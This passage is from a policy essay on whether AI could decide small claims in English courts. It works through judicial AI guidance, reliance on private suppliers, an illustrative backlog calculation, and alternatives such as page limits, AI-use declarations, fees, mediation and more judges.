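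Neither the statement nor the judiciary's more detailed guidance appears to bind the Supreme Court. The statement guides senior judges who work with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) applies to judges for whom the Lady Chief Justice or the Senior President of Tribunals is responsible. Supreme Court justices answer to neither because theirs is a separate court for the whole UK, so Lord Sales was not departing from his own court's rules. But a pilot on small claims would take place in the county court, where the policy does apply, and would also need legislation.

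The AI summaries in the tax case *Evans v HMRC* are an example of what the policy permits. The judge, Christopher McNall, had to settle a procedural question on the papers and pointed out that he did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. These conditions were nearly ideal for AI assistance, and the parties kept their usual rights of appeal. The case offers little guidance on a claim like the decorator's.

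*Evans* is well known because McNall chose to explain what he had done. Judges don't generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so published decisions are a poor guide to how many of them use AI. Legal Futures reported that Vos thought some judges would probably be tempted to use it in ways the guidance does not allow. The courts could find out more by logging the use of approved tools, but this would miss judges who use a chatbot on a private phone.

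The government's plans are also mostly about assistance. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan for Justice*, published in July 2025, covers work such as transcription, search and administration, and says that AI should support human judgment, not replace it. Ministers could change that policy, and long waiting lists give them a reason to. But Sargeant's review for the Nuffield Foundation found little independent evidence on how even the existing tools affect the public.

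### Dependence on private suppliers

Courts do not build the AI models they use. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's April 2025 guidance had a section on Copilot Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that judges can use through their official accounts. The requirement to keep data in the UK protects confidential papers, but it does not give the courts control over how the model works, what it costs or when Microsoft replaces it.

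In *Delegated by default?*, a November 2026 report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, Natalie Byrom argues that courts and government increasingly rely on private technology companies by default, according to ExChange Wales. She writes about family justice, where cases are more sensitive than a dispute over a hallway. But the same could happen with small claims if the courts bought a tool to summarise files, then let it draft decisions, and never decided whether a private company's system should have that role.

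Byrom's report also covers tools that the parties use themselves, which could undermine efforts "to de-escalate conflict" (Hilborne, 2026, *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"*). The same could happen in small claims mediation. If the decorator and the homeowner each have a chatbot telling them they are bound to win, the mediator will find it harder to bring them to an agreement in an hour on the phone.

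Dependence on a supplier would matter more if AI made the decisions. A human judge can still sign off a case if the summarising tool stops working, but a court with an AI judge would need to keep enough human judges in reserve to take over. On appeal, a judge who suspects that the system misread a common parking contract may want to run the same version again on similar cases, but the supplier may have withdrawn it by then. The courts would need a contract that let them keep each version for as long as people could challenge its decisions.

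## Whether AI decisions would shorten the queue, and what else might

The main practical attraction of AI adjudication is that it might save judges time. How much it saves depends on how often losing parties ask for human review and how long each review takes. A short calculation, using illustrative numbers that do not describe any particular court, shows how easily the saving can disappear.

### A sum with four numbers

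Suppose *A* claims a month need a decision. AI decides a share *s* of them, and someone asks for human review in a share *r* of the cases AI has decided. Each review takes *k* times as much of a judge's time as an ordinary case. Measured in ordinary cases, the judges' monthly work is then:

*A*(1 − *s*) + *A* × *s* × *r* × *k*

The first part is the cases that judges still decide themselves, and the second is the time they spend on reviews.

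If judges have time for 1,000 cases a month and 1,280 arrive, the queue grows by 280 a month without AI. Benefit appeals are in roughly this position, since HMCTS counted 16,520 new appeals and 12,987 disposals in July 2026.

Suppose AI decides half the cases, 20% of its decisions go to review, and a review takes half as long as an ordinary case. The judges then have 640 cases of their own, plus reviews that take as long as 64 more. The total of 704 leaves them time to reduce the backlog. If 80% of the AI's decisions go to review and each review takes as long as an ordinary case, the total is 1,152, and the queue still grows, though more slowly than before.

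With these numbers, the queue stops growing only if *r* multiplied by *k* is below about 0.56. If each review were a full rehearing (*k* = 1), the court could keep up as long as fewer than about 56% of AI decisions went to review. If a review took a quarter as long as a full rehearing, the court could review every decision and still keep up.

The calculation so far assumes that every case takes the same time, but the proposal is to give AI small or simple cases. Suppose that half the cases are simple and that each takes a quarter of the judge time of the others. If the average case still takes one unit of judge time, a simple case takes 0.4 units and a harder one takes 1.6. AI would then decide half the cases but do only a fifth of the work. The 640 harder cases alone would take 1,024 units, which is more than the judges can handle even if nobody asks for a review.

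| Illustration | Judges' work | Effect on the queue |
|---|---|---|
| No AI decisions | 1,280 | Grows by 280 a month |
| Equal cases, 20% reviewed at half length | 704 | Shrinks by up to 296 a month |
| Equal cases, 80% reviewed at full length | 1,152 | Grows by 152 a month |
| Simple cases to AI, 20% reviewed at half length | 1,050 | Grows by 50 a month |
| Simple cases to AI, 80% reviewed at full length | 1,229 | Grows by 229 a month |

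In the last two rows, the length of a review is given relative to the length of the simple case. A court in this position would be tempted to give AI some of the harder cases too, because each would save four times as much time as a simple case. Starting with simple cases is sensible for accuracy, but it reduces a backlog slowly.

### When AI also writes the appeal

Few people appeal against small claims decisions now, partly because appealing is hard. The loser has to find a mistake in the judgment, explain it in writing within 21 days and pay a fee. A chatbot can find the mistake and write the explanation in a minute, so a review rate of 80% may be more plausible than the current rate suggests.

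Suppose an AI system orders the homeowner in Leeds to pay the decorator's £900 bill. If a review costs £151, as a small claims appeal does now, and he gets the fee back if he wins, asking for one makes financial sense if his chance of winning is above about 14%. If he also had to pay a barrister £850 that he could not recover, he would need a chance of about 95%. A free review would be worth asking for however poor his chances, and he might keep his £900 while he waited. The decorator might also want a review if the system had awarded her only £600.

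A court could control this by having a judge first consider requests for review on paper. Suppose 80% of AI decisions lead to a request, and the judge spends a tenth of an ordinary case's time on each and allows a quarter of them to go to a full rehearing. In the version with equal cases, the judges' work falls from 1,152 to about 819, and the queue shrinks.

But article 6 is most likely to require a full rehearing in short disputes about one fact, such as whether the homeowner knew about the damp plaster. At the paper stage, a judge who spends ten minutes with the file might miss the same text message that the AI system missed, and refuse a rehearing. This stage saves time by removing some of the protection that makes AI decisions acceptable when a party has not agreed to them.

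### Claims that already end without a judge

*A* in the calculation must count only claims that need a judge's decision. Including every county court claim would greatly overstate the time saved, because AI could decide nine in ten of them and still spare judges very little work. About 346,000 of the 368,000 judgments that the Law Gazette reported for April to June 2026 were default judgments, which seldom need a judge, and only 12,000 claims went to trial.

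AI adjudication might also reduce the number of defaults. Some people ignore a claim because they owe the money, but others are probably daunted by the process and would find a quick online decision, with a chatbot's help, less daunting. If 5% of those 346,000 defendants had contested the claim, the courts would have had about 17,000 more defended cases in the quarter, a rise of about 21%. At the current ratio of trials to defences, that would eventually add about 2,500 trials each quarter. Many of these defendants would have a good defence, so this would be a gain for justice, but it would not shorten the queue.

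### Cheaper decisions attract more claims

In the favourable version of the calculation, with equal cases, each new claim takes an average of 0.55 of the judge time an ordinary case needs. The judges reach their limit when *A* is about 1,818, 42% more than the original 1,280. If quick, cheap decisions attracted that many extra claims, the backlog would stop shrinking.

Two American scholars, Richard Posner and George Priest, argued decades ago that long waits deter people from suing, so whenever a court cuts its delays it attracts more cases, which can bring the delays back. *The duration of personal injury litigation* (2000) tested the idea on a programme to reduce delay in one court. The programme led to earlier settlements and verdicts. The paper found no sign that a larger share of cases went to trial, but strong evidence that people filed more cases each year.

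That is only one court and one type of claim, but there is also evidence on what happens when claims become easier to write. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases. The share that people brought or defended without a lawyer rose from a long-run average of 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. The increase was concentrated in types of case with formulaic documents, which chatbots can produce easily, and did not appear in more complex ones.

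Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that simple and complex cases involve different people. Those who sue over patents or shares tend to be rich enough to hire a lawyer, while economic hardship drives other people to sue without one. It also points out that the proportion without lawyers rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, long before chatbots. This is a fair criticism of the claim that AI caused the whole rise. It is a weaker objection to the general point that people bring more claims when claiming gets easier, and hardship may itself make people more sensitive to cost.

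The break-even figure of 1,818 assumes that half of the extra claims would still need a judge, but people would probably bring more of the cases that had become quick to decide. If AI decided all the extra ones, each would take a tenth of the judge time of an ordinary case, and *A* could reach 4,240 before the relief disappeared. Local Government Lawyer reported that Vos expects parties to accept machine decisions almost automatically once they see how quick and cheap these are. If he is right, AI's share of the cases would grow along with the total.

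Extra claims also bring some benefit. At the break-even point, the judges work as hard as before, but 1,818 people a month get a decision on their claim instead of 1,000. Whether that counts as success depends on whether AI adjudication is meant to relieve judges or to settle disputes.

### Other ways to shorten the queue

Without AI decisions, other remedies would have to cut the work in the illustration by about 22%, or give the judges 28% more time, for the judges to keep up. The proposals address different parts of the problem.

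| Remedy | What it targets | Cost to honest litigants | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page limit | Length | Low, unless the case is complicated | Higher courts already use limits |
| Costs orders | Length and quality | Fear of a large bill | Little on AI-written claims |
| Declaring AI use in evidence | Quality | Low, but awkward for people who need help with writing | Too new to judge |
| Higher fees | Number | High | Tribunal claims fell by up to 70% |
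| Automated sifting | Quality and number | High if it rejects good claims | AI-style writing is a poor guide to merit |
| Online mediation | Number of hearings | An hour, and pressure to accept less | About 28% of mediations settle |
| AI assistance | Judge time per case | Low if judges check the output | Trials at an early stage |
| More judges | Capacity | None directly | Waits fell, perhaps partly for other reasons |

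### Shorter documents and better evidence

Sir Colin Birss suggested his page limit in the autumn of 2026, a month before he became Master of the Rolls. Rose reported that litigants in person would have perhaps five pages to explain their case and could attach unlimited exhibits. The Supreme Court and the Court of Appeal have page limits, and Birss asked why the lower courts have none and said, "I propose to do it."

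A page limit would probably bring the most benefit for the least effort of all the proposals. At two minutes a page, a judge could read five pages in ten minutes, and a chatbot that can write 300 pages can also cut them down to five. Birss thinks AI often helps litigants in person to explain their cases more clearly and make more relevant points, so he does not want to stop them using it. A limit would be hardest on someone with a long and complicated history, such as an employee who alleges twenty incidents of harassment over three years.

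Litigants could get around a page limit by putting more argument in the exhibits, for example in a 60-page "chronology". To prevent this, the court would have to restrict exhibits to original documents, such as photographs, messages and contracts. A page limit also doesn't restrict the number of claims or applications, so a litigant could file ten five-page applications instead of one of fifty pages, and the court would have just as much to read.

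Sir Robert Buckland wants judges to make more use of costs orders. Litigants once had to pay a lawyer to write more, which kept documents short, and he argued that AI has removed that restraint. He reportedly thinks the existing rules on unreasonable conduct are sufficient, provided courts make clear that they cover conduct involving AI. He wants courts to warn litigants at the start that they must check their authorities and facts and leave out irrelevant material, and that they may have to pay for the waste if they do not.

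Buckland distinguishes someone who honestly believes an invented case is real from someone who keeps relying on it after learning that it does not exist. This distinction would protect most honest litigants if they knew about it. Many will hear only that they could face a bill, which may deter cautious people with good claims more than reckless people with bad ones. An order also comes after the court has read the documents, and has little effect on someone with no money. It can even create work, as the order against Steven Orton did.

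The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, was more concerned with evidence. Its final report in October 2026 recommended that witnesses of fact declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Expert witnesses would make a similar declaration, with enough detail for the other side to test their evidence. Lawyers would not have to declare AI help with other documents if they took professional responsibility for them.

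The purpose is to have witnesses give evidence in their own words. If a chatbot turned the decorator's "I think I told him about the damp" into "I clearly informed the defendant of the defect", it would have changed the substance of her evidence. A declaration would not stop a dishonest witness, since nobody can reliably tell how a statement was written, but it might prompt an honest one to check the chatbot's changes.

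Litigants in person were outside the working group's remit, so its recommendations leave out many of the people this debate is about. The group called for urgent work on guidance for them. According to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*, the group had explained in its interim report that this is difficult because AI helps these people get justice, which makes discouraging its use undesirable, and because no professional regulator supervises their conduct. Declarations would in any case have little effect on the queue, because they don't reduce the number or length of claims.

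### Fewer cases for judges to decide

Higher fees would reduce the number of claims more surely than any other remedy. The illustration requires a cut of only 22%. New Law Journal's *Tribunal fees get the push* (2017) reports that the employment tribunal fees of 2013, which ranged from £160 to £1,200, cut claims by as much as 70%.

Fees are a poor way to separate bad claims from good ones. In *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the UK Supreme Court found that fees had caused a greater fall in claims for small sums and claims that did not seek money. A single worker had to pay £390 in total for the simplest type of claim, so someone owed £300 in wages would have been foolish to sue unless they were almost certain to win and get the fee back. The court held that fees can deny access to justice even to people who can afford them, by making it irrational to bring a claim.

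Lord Briggs treats this decision as ruling out higher fees to deter AI-written claims. He is right about fees on the 2013 scale, but the court did not forbid fees altogether. It accepted that deterring claims without merit was a legitimate aim, and noted that fees for small claims in the ordinary courts are related to the sum at stake. A modest rise in the £70 fee on a £900 claim might well be lawful, but it would probably be ineffective, since a fee low enough not to deter good claims will not stop many bad ones. In October 2025 David Lammy, the justice secretary, ruled out bringing back fees in employment tribunals, the Law Gazette reported.

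Automated sifting can mean helping people before they file or rejecting claims afterwards. In 2016 Briggs recommended the first kind, in an online court with built-in triage that would help people without lawyers put a grievance into a form that the court and their opponent could understand. This would improve the quality of claims while placing almost no burden on honest litigants. It would also make claims easier to bring, so it could well lengthen the queue.

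Rejecting claims is riskier. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are hopeless, and a system flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 180 hopeless claims and 40 reasonable ones. A court that relied on the system would reject those 40 reasonable claims unless a judge checked all 220. Hopeless claims also tend to take up less of a judge's time, so rejecting them saves less time than rejecting the same number of typical claims.

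A court also should not treat AI-style writing as a sign that a claim is hopeless. *The New Pro Se* found that US courts were more likely to dismiss complaints flagged as AI-written, but that tendency doesn't show whether a particular claim is hopeless. The student who beat SSE over a defunct meter had also used AI. Software that rejects a claim without a judge has decided the case, so this kind of sifting is a form of AI adjudication.

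Mediation has the best data, because it has been compulsory for most small claims in England and Wales since 2024. The government predicted that this would cut hearings by 15–55% and save 1,400 to 5,200 days of judges' time a year. Between August 2024 and August 2025, mediators handled 56,268 cases and settled 19,536 of them, or 35%, according to a minister's parliamentary answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament. HMCTS's monthly figures for the twelve months to July 2026 add up to about 85,000 mediations and 23,600 settlements, or 28%. The settlement rate fell as mediation reached more people, presumably because the newcomers were less willing to compromise.

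Some lawyers nonetheless view the scheme more favourably now. Fuller, Allchorne and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Compulsory small claims mediation update* that those who had expected it to do more harm than good were perhaps too cautious.

But not every mediated settlement saves a hearing, because many of these claims would have settled or collapsed before trial anyway. Even the government's most optimistic forecast, a saving of 5,200 sitting days, is only 7% of the 74,300 it funded in the civil courts for 2025/26. The courts have also had most of this benefit already, and small claims still take most of a year to reach trial. Mediation would shorten the wait much further only if it worked better or covered more claims. For the decorator, mediation means an hour on the phone and perhaps some pressure to accept £600 for work worth £900.

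AI might help parties settle. Legal Futures' *Let AI help manage cases, says president of Supreme Court* reports that Vos has proposed using AI to drive the mediation built into the online claims service, so that the parties keep receiving "regular logical proposals" for settling. A human mediator has an hour, but an AI system could suggest £700 in March and then, after seeing new photographs, explain in April why £650 was more realistic. Neither side would have to accept, so this would raise far fewer legal problems than AI adjudication. Vos also suggested letting AI take "very minor decisions", such as extending a deadline by a few days. Those are AI decisions too, but they would reduce the number of applications without settling who wins.

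### More judge time

Briggs thinks AI assistance will not raise productivity nearly enough. Whether that is right depends on how many extra claims arrive. Suppose a small claim takes a judge 30 minutes of reading and an hour of hearing, and a good AI summary halves the reading. The judge saves 15 minutes out of 90, or 17%, which is not far short of the 22% needed in the illustration. If the number of claims doubled, assistance would fall far short. It might save more time in tribunals, where judges spend longer on reading and on written judgments.

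The Ministry of Justice announced a pilot of AI assistants for Crown Court judges in June 2026, Scottish Legal News reported. The assistants would analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases that are ready for trial. Identifying which cases are ready could be useful in civil courts too. If the decorator's hearing has to stop because nobody brought the photographs, the judge loses an hour, which is more time than most summaries would save.

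Appointing more judges is the least novel idea and the easiest to defend. The government said it had recruited up to 1,000 judges and tribunal members in a year, across all courts and tribunals. It attributed falling waits in the county court to this recruitment, more remote hearings and funding for sitting days. The Law Gazette pointed to other possible causes, including the high proportion of default judgments. Still, a new district judge can hear any small claim, simple or not, without a change in the law or concerns about consent. The obstacle is money. Shorter waits would also attract more claims, whether judges or AI systems had shortened them.

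### Which remedies fit with AI decisions

Several of these remedies would make AI adjudication work better. A page limit would shorten the file for the AI system and for any judge who reviewed its decision. Declarations about evidence would matter more than they do now, because polished writing can sway an AI judge. A refundable fee for asking for human review, with help for people on low incomes, would discourage hopeless requests. It would be easier to justify than a higher fee for starting a claim, because the person paying would already have had one decision.

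Mediation would combine less well with AI decisions. If the more reasonable people settle, a larger share of the disputes left for AI will be between stubborn people, who are more likely to ask for a review. A court that tested AI adjudication on cases that hadn't gone through mediation could therefore underestimate how often people would ask for one.

More judges, AI assistance and better mediation could make AI adjudication unnecessary if the excess of claims is moderate. In the illustration, suppose mediation removed another 10% of cases, and page limits and AI assistance together cut the time per case by 10%. The judges' work would fall from 1,280 to 1,037, and they would need only 4% more time to keep up.

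If 2,000 cases arrived each month instead, the same measures would leave 1,620, and the courts would need 62% more judge time, which ministers are unlikely to pay for. On the favourable assumptions about review and equal cases, AI adjudication would cut the work to 1,100 on its own and to 891 with the other measures. The case for letting AI decide would therefore be much stronger if Briggs's tsunami arrived.

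Employment tribunals are already close to that position, since they received about two cases for each one they closed in the year to July 2026. But many of their disputes are hard to give to AI, such as discrimination claims in which several witnesses disagree about what a manager said. The small debt and parking claims that would suit AI better are in the county court, where the queue is under less pressure.
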